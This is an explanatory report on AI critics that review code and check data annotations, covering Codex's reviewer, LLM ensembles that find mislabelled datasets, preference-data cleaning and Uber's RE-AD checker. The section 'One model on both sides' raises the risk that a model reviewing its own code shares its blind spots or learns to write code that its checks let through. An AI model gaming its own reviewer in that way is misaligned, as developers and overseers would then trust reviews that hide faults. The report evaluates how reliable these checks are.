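Suppose a bug would take 120 minutes to fix later, a comment pointing it out takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should show the comment if it is more than 21% likely to be right (30/140). A comment about an awkward variable name might save only 12 minutes, so it would need to be about 94% likely to be right (30/32). A comment that saved less than the 10 minutes needed to check it would not be worth showing even if it were certain to be right.

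Verification time can change the threshold a lot. Trębacz recalled several times when a comment on her older code seemed wrong at first, and only an hour's investigation showed that it was right. If checking takes 60 minutes in the first example, the threshold rises from 21% to 57%.

OpenAI favoured precision and accepted somewhat lower recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that safety measures often fail because they are so slow or noisy that people stop using them. On the code-hosting site GitHub, Codex posts only issues in its two highest priority classes, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Teams can change what counts, for example by telling it to treat typos in documentation as high priority.

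A checker used during training can score a model's code automatically. False alarms matter much less when no person has to read each complaint, so the main aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. The checker can also have extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate developers.

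A critic for annotators falls between these two cases. Annotators have to read its comments, so false alarms waste their time and can mislead them. But their job is already to examine the answer, so checking a comment interrupts them less than it would a developer trying to finish a change. A missed bug can also leave a faulty answer in the training data with a good rating. Under the formula, it would therefore often be better to show annotators more comments than developers would see, provided they have the time and tools to check them.

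### How developers responded

Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

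None of these percentages measures precision. Some developers postpone a fix they agree with, and others make a change just to satisfy the reviewer. A change may also leave the fault in place. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) describes a function that should reject any quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the developer adds a check for negative numbers. The function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero.

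Alenezi simulated the later history of 441 such complaints about small Python programs. A simple rule marked a complaint as resolved once somebody had edited the line it referred to. The rule marked 72.9% of the cases where the fault remained as resolved. Alenezi built partial repairs and relapses into these histories, so the figure can't be applied to Codex, but it shows how misleading an edited line can be as a sign that a fault is fixed.

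An independent study found a similar acceptance rate for Codex's comments, using a different measure. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected coding agents' review comments on popular open-source Python projects. Developers had marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot.

The lower figure does not make Codex the worst reviewer, because the three products comment on different things. Functional defects accounted for 88.6% of the resolved Codex comments, while Copilot's resolved comments were often about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. A documentation problem such as a typo in a code comment is easy to fix and hard to dispute.

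Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions under comments that developers had left unresolved, across all three products. In 67, the developer said the suggestion was wrong. In another 112, the code was intentional, often for reasons the agent couldn't see. But in 114, the developer had accepted the comment and never marked it as resolved. An unresolved comment is therefore weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

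### One model on both sides

The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss its own mistakes when reviewing, or learn to write code that its own checks let through. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly. They compare how often the reviewer finds issues worth acting on in Codex-written and human-written code, and conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective".

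OpenAI's own data give some reason for caution. Besides the gap between 46% and 53%, OpenAI tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, using different compute limits. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and lowering the limit reduced its performance more on Codex's code. Codex's bugs may be harder for any reviewer to find, but the same pattern would appear if the reviewer shared a blind spot with Codex. A shared blind spot would also hide bugs that neither people nor Codex had noticed, and the test could not reveal these because it included only confirmed bugs.

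Comment counts from GitHub do not suggest that coding agents generally review their own work leniently. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) compared four products that both write and review code. Three of them left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests. The typical differences were small, though, and a minority of heavily criticised pull requests accounted for much of the gap. The counts also can't reveal errors that a product makes when writing code and misses when reviewing it, because those errors produce no comment.

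A developer who sees no comments may also conclude that there are no bugs. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had already started to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but they give no figure. The drop is encouraging, though it could come from many other changes in how the company writes and tests code.

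### The reviewer in 2026

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex on bugs its own reviewers had missed. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how Datadog rebuilt pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each as if it were new. Datadog then asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference, and they said yes in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined.

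This test avoids a weakness of CriticGPT's set of naturally occurring bugs, which included only bugs that a contractor had noticed. But the Datadog engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they read the comments. A warning that looks decisive after an incident might have been one of several doubtful ones during the original review. OpenAI described the test in a customer story for its own product and did not report a false-alarm rate on harmless changes.

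In July 2026 OpenAI added a way for teams to give the reviewer knowledge that isn't in the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes short written rules that a team stores in its repository. One of OpenAI's own rules protects the names of certain internal messages. If someone renames one, other software that listens for the old name stops receiving the message, even though the change looks like harmless tidying and the program still compiles.

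On a test set of known rule violations, Codex found 98% of the problems it was required to find with the rules and 58.3% without them. The set also included safe changes that Codex should leave alone, but Srikanth reports no numbers for those. Broad rules "could easily create noise", so the advice is to keep each rule narrow and state what a developer may safely do instead. Annotation guidelines present much the same problem, since a checking model can't reliably enforce an unwritten convention.

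Srikanth still calls Codex "an additional reviewer" and leaves enforcement to tests and required approvals. But Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, described a stricter process inside OpenAI in a podcast, according to a Chinese-language report by 龙, *Codex主管Tibo*. He said every pull request must go through an AI security scan, and a security flag automatically blocks the change from being merged. He also said the models had become superhuman at reviewing code for both correctness and security.

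## Finding wrong labels in finished datasets

Most annotations can't be tested the way a developer can often test a code review comment, by running the code. Someone has to reread both texts to find out whether an annotator was right to mark a summary as unfaithful to its article, and few projects can pay for that across a whole dataset. Nahum and colleagues used language models to pick out the items worth rereading, then reread those items themselves.

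### How an item gets flagged

The study used four datasets from TRUE, a collection for testing whether one text is factually consistent with another. Each item has a source text and a second text. The label is 1 if the source supports everything in the second text and 0 otherwise. In MNBM, the second texts are machine-written summaries of news articles. BEGIN has chatbot replies based on Wikipedia passages, VitaminC has claims about Wikipedia sentences, and PAWS has automatically generated paraphrases.

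Four models labelled the items afresh, each with four differently worded prompts. The main results use only the two best models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, as Nahum and colleagues explain in an appendix. Each prompt asks for a single character, 0 or 1, and the researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to that character. They then averaged the eight results for each item:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈) / 8

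Each term is the probability that one model, with one prompt, gave to label 1. The combined models, called an ensemble, assign label 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The method flags an item when the ensemble's label differs from the recorded one and its confidence is above a chosen threshold.

In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and lists her years as First Lady. The chatbot's reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The recorded label was 0, but the ensemble's p was 0.98, so it assigned a label of 1 with a confidence of 0.98. This made the item a strong candidate for a labeling error, and the experts decided that 1 was correct.

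Some of these errors may come from the conversion of BEGIN's three labels to two. BEGIN's trained annotators chose whether the source supports the reply, contradicts it, or does neither, and TRUE later merged the last two options into 0. An annotator who found the reply too vague may have chosen "neither", which TRUE then labeled the same way as a contradiction.

The threshold matters because the ensemble is not always highly confident when it disagrees with a wrong label. In one MNBM source, a 15-year-old drove a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends. The summary describes him as "driving a taxi on a night taxi", yet its recorded label was 1 (consistent). The ensemble put the probability of label 1 at 0.19, which gives label 0 with a confidence of 0.81. A threshold of 0.95 would have missed this error.

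In the study, the experts read every test item where the ensemble's label differed from the recorded one, regardless of confidence. They saw the items in shuffled order without either label, scored them separately, and then discussed any disagreements.

### How many labels were wrong

Each dataset contributed 160 test items. The published percentages convert to these counts:

| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label proved wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
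|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 (39.4%) | 27 (16.9%) | 43% |
| BEGIN | 55 (34.4%) | 34 (21.2%) | 62% |
| VitaminC | 28 (17.5%) | 13 (8.1%) | 46% |
| PAWS | 36 (22.5%) | 10 (6.2%) | 28% |
| Total | 182 | 84 | 46% |

In MNBM, 27 of the 63 disagreements were label errors by the annotators, and the other 36 were mistakes by the ensemble. But when the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disagreements were label errors.

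The figures of 6% and 21% are shares of all test labels that proved wrong. Nahum and colleagues write in a caption that "LLMs detect between 6% and 21% of label errors", which is easy to misread as recall, the share of wrong labels that the models caught. Because 160 items is a small sample, the researchers also calculated a plausible lower bound for the error rate in each full dataset. These bounds range from 3% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN.

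BEGIN had the worst result, even though three annotators labelled each item after two pilot studies and their reported agreement was 0.7, where 1 is perfect. This illustrates Klie and colleagues' warning that agreement alone cannot show that labels are correct.

The method worked well for directing human effort. The 182 disagreements contained 84 errors, while a random sample of 182 from the same 640 items would have contained about 24. It was also cheap. At the paper's prices, running GPT-4 and PaLM2 with all four prompts cost about $19 for the 640 items, while three crowd workers per item cost $572 for 400 items.

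### The labels taken on trust

When the ensemble agreed with the recorded label, as it did for 458 of the 640 items, the study treated that label as gold without checking it. A wrong label was therefore counted as correct if the models had made the same mistake as the original annotators.

The study could therefore find errors only among labels the ensemble had disagreed with, so the ensemble's recall without a confidence threshold is 100% by construction. Its true recall depends on how many of those 458 items are mislabelled. If 2% are, the ensemble missed nine errors and its recall was 90%. If 10% are, it missed 46 and its recall was 65%. Reading a random hundred of these items would have helped considerably to distinguish the two cases. Nahum and colleagues do not list this gap among their limitations, but it means that their error rates are minimums, since further reading could only add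 to them.

The experts' work suggests that such errors exist. Before discussion, they gave the same label 75.7% of the time. When they discussed their disagreements, 69.3% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one of them had noticed a contradiction the other had missed. If two people who know the guidelines can miss a contradiction, an annotator and a model can both miss one too.

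The experts were two of the paper's authors, who had an interest in finding errors. Hiding both labels from them was a safeguard, but they would have known that every item was contested. The test would have been stronger with outside experts and some uncontested items mixed in.

A second experiment in the same paper could detect errors that the models shared with the crowd, because experts had scored every item. It used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that crowd workers and experts had already scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as fluency and coherence. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd's median score as the label to check and the experts' median as the standard. They counted a disagreement only when the scores were more than one point apart. At every level of confidence, the models (here GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash) were closer to the experts than the crowd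 was. F1 for finding errors was between 0.6 and 0.7, which allows for a fair number of missed errors or false flags.

The paper also compares the models with crowd workers on the TRUE items. The workers' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07, and when all three called an item consistent, it was inconsistent 37.9% of the time. But these workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and the researchers rejected 49.2% of their submissions, so the comparison shows little about trained annotators. Nahum and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose the two extremes, minimally qualified workers and experts, and had already filtered out the worst submissions. They accept that trained workers may do better. The SummEval workers, who had at least 10,000 approved tasks, agreed with one another almost as well as the experts did.

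They have a better answer to another worry, that the models might have seen these public datasets in training. A model that had memorised the labels would tend to repeat the errors and so be worse at finding them.

### Flipping, filtering and rescoring

Having experts reread a large training set is usually impractical, even if they read only the flagged items. Nahum and colleagues tried two automatic repairs: removing the flagged items (filtering) and replacing their labels with the ensemble's (flipping). They applied each repair to the training data for two versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, and tested the trained models on the corrected test set. Either repair improved performance by up to 4% when the threshold for flagging was high. Making the same changes to randomly chosen items did not help.

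Flipping the flagged labels worked better than filtering them out at high confidence. At a 95% threshold, the ensemble flagged about 9% of the training labels, or 90 in a dataset of 1,000. If two-thirds of those flags are right, flipping corrects 60 labels and spoils 30. With no threshold there would be about 260 flags, and if 46% are right, as in the test set, flipping corrects 120 labels and spoils 140. The threshold matters so much because flipping two-way labels helps only if more than half the flags are right. Filtering raises the share of correct labels whenever the flagged ones are wrong more often than the rest, but it leaves less data.

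Correcting the test labels had a larger effect. The researchers scored nine models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen consistent item above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. GPT-4's score rose from 0.81 to 0.93, the "up to 15%" gain in the paper's summary, and it moved from third place to first. PaLM2 rose from sixth to third, and DeBERTa fell from second to eighth.

The correction could only raise the ensemble's measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, because it changed labels only where the ensemble had disagreed with them, and always to the ensemble's choice. On the counts above, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 84.7%. The size of the rise is a real finding, since the experts could have sided with the annotators every time. But the study had no way to find errors that the models shared with the annotators, and correcting those would have lowered the scores. GPT-4o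 was not in the ensemble and still gained 12%, though it probably makes many of the same mistakes as GPT-4.

DeBERTa's score fell on the corrected labels because it classified too few texts as consistent. Among items whose original and corrected labels matched, 36% were consistent, and DeBERTa classified 35% as consistent. Among items whose original label was wrong, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa classified only 36% that way. Nahum and colleagues think it learned this bias from flawed training labels. The original test labels had the same bias, which raised DeBERTa's score on the benchmark.

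### Detectors that learn from the labels they check

Methods for finding wrong labels predate chatbots. The usual one is to train a model on the dataset itself and look for items with high loss, meaning that the model gives the recorded label a low probability.

When there are only two possible labels, the loss measures the same thing as the ensemble's confidence. In the Clinton example, the ensemble gives the recorded label a probability of 0.02, so the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. A confidence threshold of 95% is equivalent to a loss threshold of 3.0.

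A detector trained on the dataset learns what to expect from the labels it is checking, so it is good at finding labels that break their usual pattern, such as a slip by an annotator who usually gets such items right. But it also tends to learn the mistakes that annotators made regularly, as DeBERTa did, so it misses them. A general-purpose language model needs no training for the job and has not learned these particular annotators' habits (unless it memorised the dataset), but it has biases of its own.

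### What Duolingo's annotators left out

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of error in labels at the language-learning company Duolingo. The company matches practice sentences to the characters in its app, so it needs to know what a sentence implies about the person saying it. For example, "My grandchildren are playing a lot" implies that the speaker is elderly. Annotators had labelled about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages with tags such as "female", "parent" or "vegetarian", following rather general instructions.

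The researchers first used GPT-4o to summarise the patterns in samples of labelled sentences, and language experts turned these summaries into stricter guidelines. They then had a model label part of the data and compared its labels with the recorded ones. They drew a sample with about two disagreements for every agreement, and one trained annotator for each of the 11 languages relabelled all of the sample in that language. A senior expert audited the work. Unlike in the study of TRUE, humans also rechecked some of the agreements, which could reveal mistakes that the model and the first annotators shared.

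Measured against the new labels, the original human labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine tags, but their recall was often around 0.5. Annotators were nearly always right when they applied a tag, but they often failed to apply one that belonged. The model caught several of these omissions. For example, annotators had not tagged the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as something a vegetarian would say.

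A supervisor who checks only the tags that annotators applied would find over 90% of them correct and see no reason to worry. Finding the missing tags requires checking the untagged sentences. There are far more of these, and most need no tag, but a model can read them all.

The recall of 0.5 probably overstates how much the annotators missed in the whole corpus, because the sample was chosen to include many disagreements. Some of the omissions were also correct under the old guidelines, because only the new ones extended "adult" to sentences about professional, financial and civic responsibilities. For the two gender tags, old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but hardly at all in English and Chinese, which looks more like a difference in how annotators interpreted the task than carelessness.

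The models made the opposite mistake, adding tags that didn't belong. They applied "parent" to sentences that merely mentioned somebody's mother, and they inferred relationships that the text did not support. On the "child" tag, the best of four models reached an F1 of only 0.44. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend using models to find omissions and leaving the decisions to people. They showed annotators the model outputs only after the annotators had made their own judgements. In production, however, Duolingo has let a model apply the tags since July 2025, with the refined guidelines as prompts. This cut about two weeks of annotators' work to three hours.

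### Wrong labels in preference data

The comparisons used for RLHF are harder to check than either of these datasets, because people can reasonably prefer different answers. Estimates of how many are wrong vary widely. For *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a widely used detector of the older type, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP.

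These figures count flagged labels, which nobody verified. The two highest are especially doubtful as error rates. The detector scores each answer separately, but in a comparison an annotator may reject a good answer because the other one was better, and the detector could easily take that for a mistake. With two possible labels, random guessing would disagree with the recorded labels half the time, so a rate of 47.8% may mean mainly that the detector could not predict these preferences.

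With no gold labels to check against, researchers usually clean the data, train a model on it and see whether the model improves. *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to find pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher, and flipped their labels. It reports that flipping 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF raised the resulting chatbot's win rate over a version without preference training from 51.0% to 55.7%. On a summarisation dataset, flipping 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

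Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping them, which seems to contradict both *RLTHF* and Nahum and colleagues. Their most reliable method was a committee of six public reward models that removed a pair when most of the six preferred the rejected answer. They trained the same chatbot on each version of the data and had a separate reward model score its answers, with these average scores:

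| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, pairs removed | Majority vote, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping helped on HH-RLHF, where *RLTHF* also reported its larger gain, and hurt on the other three datasets. This makes sense because when most labels are right, a flag is more likely to be false and a flip is more likely to do damage. HH-RLHF is the only one of the four datasets with any sign of a very high error rate.

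Flipping can also fail when both answers are bad. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a bad prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to such a prompt are likely to be generic or made up, so swapping the labels just teaches the model to prefer the other bad answer. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) found six sources of unreliability in the Anthropic data, including pairs where both answers give harmful advice and pairs where annotators agree about what is wrong but not about how serious it is. Nahum and colleagues did not face this problem because one of their two labels had to be right.

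A single language model judge did worse than the committee. GPT-4o had to pick a winner even when both answers were harmful, so it kept about half of those pairs. The committee's members tended to disagree on them, so the committee removed more. On HelpSteer2, removing the pairs that GPT-4o disagreed with made the chatbot worse than not cleaning the data (5.66 against 6.51). The comparison may have favored the committee somewhat, because the scorer was also a reward model, and reward models may prefer similar answers. Yeh and Li also point out that their approach cannot measure recall or false flags.

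Human checking improved a reward model much more than checking by language models did in an experiment by the Chinese AI company Skywork. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset, then added preference pairs that had been checked in different ways. Checking by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human checking improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone.

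The human checkers had a lot of help, though. In a second test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. When they also had model-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which added search engines and language models for checking facts and running code, it was 3.2 points. The best results came from people who used models as tools but made the final judgment themselves. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so today's would probably do better on their own.

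All of this assumes there is a true preference for the label to match. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, try to separate errors from legitimate differences on subjective tasks such as recognising emotion. They include an item and its label among the examples in a model's prompt, then ask the model to label the same item. The model could copy the label from the prompt, so if it gives a different one, they treat the recorded label as suspect and replace it. Human evaluations supported the corrections, but the method still depends on which interpretations the model treats as reasonable.

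Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences are not real preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no view on it. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from data on harmful content, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. These annotators' answers leaned in a particular direction, since removing random answers should have changed few majorities. Choosing whom to filter out therefore also affects what a chatbot trained on the data will treat as harmful.

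Asking annotators to confirm their own choices may not help much either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between texts, and their choice was then secretly swapped for the one they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also deliberately corrupted training labels and found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the strength of the reward signal. Yet the reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers, the usual test, hardly changed. A company that relied on that test could miss serious damage to its dataset.

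## Checking annotators' work as they write it at Uber

Uber AI Solutions, Uber's data-labelling business, tries to catch mistakes while the annotator still has the text open, rather than after the dataset is finished. Its system, RE-AD (short for "requirement adherence"), compares the text with the client's guidelines and warns the annotator about anything that seems to break them. Malreddy and colleagues, who built it, tested it on artificial conversations and then followed a month of live use.

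### Splitting the guidelines into rules

A client's guidelines usually arrive as a long document that mixes requirements with other information. A language model extracts candidate rules from this document, then checks that each one contains a single requirement and does not overlap with another rule. It splits candidates that contain more than one requirement and merges those that overlap. For example, it would split "Greet the customer and stay professional" into two rules.

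Malreddy and colleagues found that the resulting rules varied by less than 5% when they repeated the process on the same document. This shows that the process is consistent, but the model could still miss the same requirement every time. *Requirement Adherence*, an earlier post on Uber's engineering blog, describes a safeguard in which people can add rules by hand and a language model checks the additions for overlap with the existing list.

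The system sorts the rules into three types and checks each type differently. These examples come from a guideline for writing conversations:

| Type | Examples | How RE-AD checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Each message has 20 to 150 words; the conversation has exactly ten turns | Ordinary Python code |
| Simple | No profanity, such as "hell"; the first message includes a greeting | Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model |
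| Subjective | Professional tone without slang; an Indian setting, shown through names and context | Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model that writes a short reason before its pass or fail verdict |

Suppose an annotator writes this reply for a bank employee, "No worries, I'll sort that out for you." Code can count the message's eight words and flag it as too short. People can disagree about whether "no worries" is professional enough for a bank, and the answer may depend on the country.

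RE-AD runs all the checks at the same time. It also stores the model's processing of the rules, so each new check only has to process the new message. The median wait is 2.3 seconds. According to Uber, annotators also see suggested fixes, along with spelling and grammar corrections.

### A test with planted errors

Malreddy and colleagues had OpenAI models write a guideline with 20 rules (eight formatting, five simple and seven subjective) and a set of conversations that obeyed all of them. The models then introduced exactly one violation into each conversation. A further step confirmed that each conversation contained only the intended error, with up to three rounds of repairs. RE-AD runs on Google's models, so it was not checking conversations written by its own models.

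RE-AD's overall F1 was 0.749, with 1.000 on formatting rules, 0.864 on simple rules and 0.551 on subjective ones. The perfect score mainly shows that two separately written programs agreed about things like word counts.

With a recall of 0.876 and a precision of 0.402 on subjective rules, RE-AD would catch about 88 out of 100 real violations while raising about 130 false flags.

Still, the larger model was wrong in only a small share of its checks. The published scores imply that roughly four in ten test conversations broke a subjective rule, so 100 violations would come from about 250 conversations. Checking each conversation against seven subjective rules makes 1,750 checks, and in 1,650 of them the conversation obeyed the rule. The 130 false flags are about 8% of those 1,650, but an annotator would still see about one false warning for every two conversations.

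Some of the "false" flags may also have been right. For simple and subjective rules, a language model, not a person, provided the correct answers, so part of the score measures whether two models agree about tone. Malreddy and colleagues say many errors on subjective rules came from ambiguous cases and cultural differences, where expert annotators often disagree too.

They also simulated expert, intermediate and novice annotators by varying how likely each was to break each type of rule. F1 stayed between 0.737 and 0.767. This is weak evidence about real novices, because every test conversation contained just one mistake, while a real novice may misunderstand the whole task and make several connected mistakes.

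### One rule at a time or all at once

Malreddy and colleagues compared RE-AD with a simpler method, which gives one model the whole list of rules and asks for all the verdicts together:

| Method | Median time | Overall F1 | Formatting | Simple | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-AD | 2.3 s | 0.749 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.551 |
| All at once, Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 s | 0.628 | 0.471 | 0.890 | 0.590 |
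| All at once, Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 s | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.612 |

A wait of 37 seconds is too long for someone in the middle of writing. RE-AD is slightly more accurate overall than Gemini 3 Pro, but only because it uses code to check the formatting rules. Both all-at-once versions did better than RE-AD on simple and subjective rules.

Malreddy and colleagues suggest that some rules depend on one another, and that splitting them up removes context a model needs. For example, a model given only the rule about professional tone might flag "Kindly do the needful" as odd, although the phrase is common in Indian business English. Adding the rule about an Indian setting gives the model a reason to accept it.

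The design of the test may also have contributed. If the planted error is the word "hell", the profanity check should flag it, but the separate check for professional tone may flag it too. The test would count the second flag as false because each conversation has only one official violation. A model that sees every rule can assign the error to just one of them.

Uber's earlier post reported the opposite, that checking everything in a single request led to "hallucinations and missed enforcements". In the later test, doing so caused problems mainly for formatting.

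The results also suggest using code for the formatting rules and one request to Gemini 3 Flash for the other twelve, a combination Malreddy and colleagues do not report trying. If Flash scored as well in this combination, it would beat RE-AD on both simple and subjective rules and take no more than about six seconds.

### A month in production

During a month of live use, annotators accepted 82% of RE-AD's flags and fixed the errors. Malreddy and colleagues describe the other 18%, which annotators dismissed, as false positives. They do not report the number of annotators, the total number of flags or how many fell under each of the three types of rule.

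This treats the annotator's response as the correct answer. But an annotator can easily accept a false flag. Changing "no worries" to "certainly" takes a few seconds, especially with a suggested fix on the screen, and disputing the flag may seem pointless if a reviewer will check the work later. An annotator can also wrongly dismiss a correct flag, perhaps because of the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

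Across all rule types, precision in the artificial test was about 63%. If it was the same in production, 37 of every 100 flags were false. Even if annotators accepted all 63 correct flags, they would have had to accept 19 of the false ones, about half, to reach an acceptance rate of 82%.

Other explanations for the gap are more favorable to the system. Subjective rules must have produced more than half the flags in the test. If they produced only about a quarter in production, because real guidelines had more rules about length and format, precision could be 82% with no change in the system. Real submissions may also have contained more mistakes. At the test's detection rates, precision would reach 82% if submissions broke an average of about two and a half of the 20 rules instead of one. A breakdown of accepted flags by rule type would help show which explanation is right, and experts could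 settle the question by judging a random sample of flags without knowing how the annotators had responded.

There is evidence from Meta that annotators do adopt a model's mistakes. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) had two groups write answers to questions about images. One group could first generate an answer with a version of Llama 3, but was told not to copy it. Auditors then compared the answers without knowing which group had written them. Overall, the two groups did about equally well on honesty, meaning accuracy. But on questions about understanding a scene, auditors judged the unassisted answer more honest in 46.7% of cases and the assisted one in 13.3%, partly because annotators had carried over details that the model invented. Google DeepMind's experiments measure deference to a checking model more directly, because the model in Meta's study generated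 answers rather than flagging faults.

Malreddy and colleagues call the 82% acceptance rate an operational estimate and say other changes may have affected it. Uber improved the labelling tool's interface during the same period, annotators gained experience, and the difficulty of the projects may have changed. Experience could have raised the rate because annotators learned to recognise real violations, or because they learned that accepting a suggestion was the quickest way to finish. The rate also leaves out every violation that RE-AD missed.

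In its earlier post, Uber says the system reduced the audits required by 80% and that it uses the system for its entire client base. A company can cut audits because the work has improved or because it has decided to trust the software. Uber gives no error rates from before and after, so the claim shows a saving in labour but not necessarily better data.

Another team at Uber measures acceptance and accuracy separately for the company's AI code reviewer, which is described in *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025). Engineers who interact with the reviewer mark 75% of its comments as useful, and about 65% of the comments lead to a fix in the same change. The team estimates the 65% figure by running the reviewer five times on the finished code and checking that the comment does not reappear. The team measures precision and recall on a separate set of code changes in which people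 have labelled the faults.

Uber could test whether RE-AD improves annotations by hiding its warnings from a random half of annotators and having experts score everyone's work without knowing who saw the warnings. Researchers have randomised model feedback on peer reviews in a similar way. Malreddy and colleagues leave RE-AD's effect on long-term data quality to future studies.

### Suggestions and blocks

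Malreddy and colleagues made RE-AD's flags optional to avoid tiring annotators with false alarms, especially on subjective rules. If flags blocked submission, annotators would have to rewrite acceptable text until Gemini 3 Pro stopped flagging its tone. Blocking would be easier to justify for formatting rules, since an eight-word message clearly breaks a 20-word minimum.

Meta's design is stricter, but it checks work after submission. A Llama 3 model grades each quality criterion separately and explains its grades, which annotators see under the label "LLM QA". If the total falls below a threshold, the system marks the work "REDO", returns it to the annotator and leaves it out of the dataset.

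In Uber's code reviewer, a second model gives each comment a confidence score, and the system drops comments that score below a threshold, which varies with the type of comment and the programming language. The system also drops whole categories of comments that engineers have rated poorly, often ones about style. RE-AD could use confidence scores too, but dropping unpopular categories would be riskier, because a client that asks for a professional tone wants annotators to follow that rule even if they dislike the reminders.

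The earlier post says Uber was building a way to collect feedback on its checks and hoped eventually to improve the prompts automatically. If that feedback is mainly whether annotators accept a flag, the system will get better at raising flags that people accept, which it could do by becoming more accurate or by favouring problems that are quick to fix.

### Similar checks at other suppliers

Other data companies have built similar tools, though most of the published figures are the companies' own claims about products they sell. Toloka's *LLM QA* describes an automatic check that runs on every submission. Like RE-AD, it assesses one criterion at a time, but it can open web pages and run code. It can also return "Unable to verify" when a link is broken or the guidelines are ambiguous, whereas RE-AD must return pass or fail even on a borderline question of tone.

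Toloka tested its checker on more than 300 real submissions, using senior reviewers' verdicts as the correct answers. In this respect, its test is stronger than Uber's. The checker caught 79.5% of the faulty submissions, and 75.6% of the submissions it rejected were faulty.

That precision is nearly double RE-AD's on subjective rules, but Toloka's checker may be no better at telling faulty work from sound work. It passed 89.9% of the sound submissions, so it wrongly failed up to about 10%, compared with about 8% for RE-AD. Precision also depends on how common faults are, and more than a quarter of Toloka's test submissions appear to have been faulty, while only about 6% of RE-AD's subjective checks involved a broken rule. Toloka chose difficult cases for its test, and precision could be lower on routine work with fewer faults.

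Toloka also gives its feedback as questions that direct annotators to the doubtful part without telling them what is wrong. This takes longer than clicking on a suggested fix, but makes it harder to accept a false flag without thinking. The labelling company Labelbox released a tool in 2024 that takes the opposite approach. *New AI-powered code and grammar critic improve quality and efficiency* (2024) shows a "Get Suggestions" button that lists possible corrections to an annotator's code or prose. The annotator can apply each one with a single click, with or without previewing it. Labelbox gives no accuracy figures.

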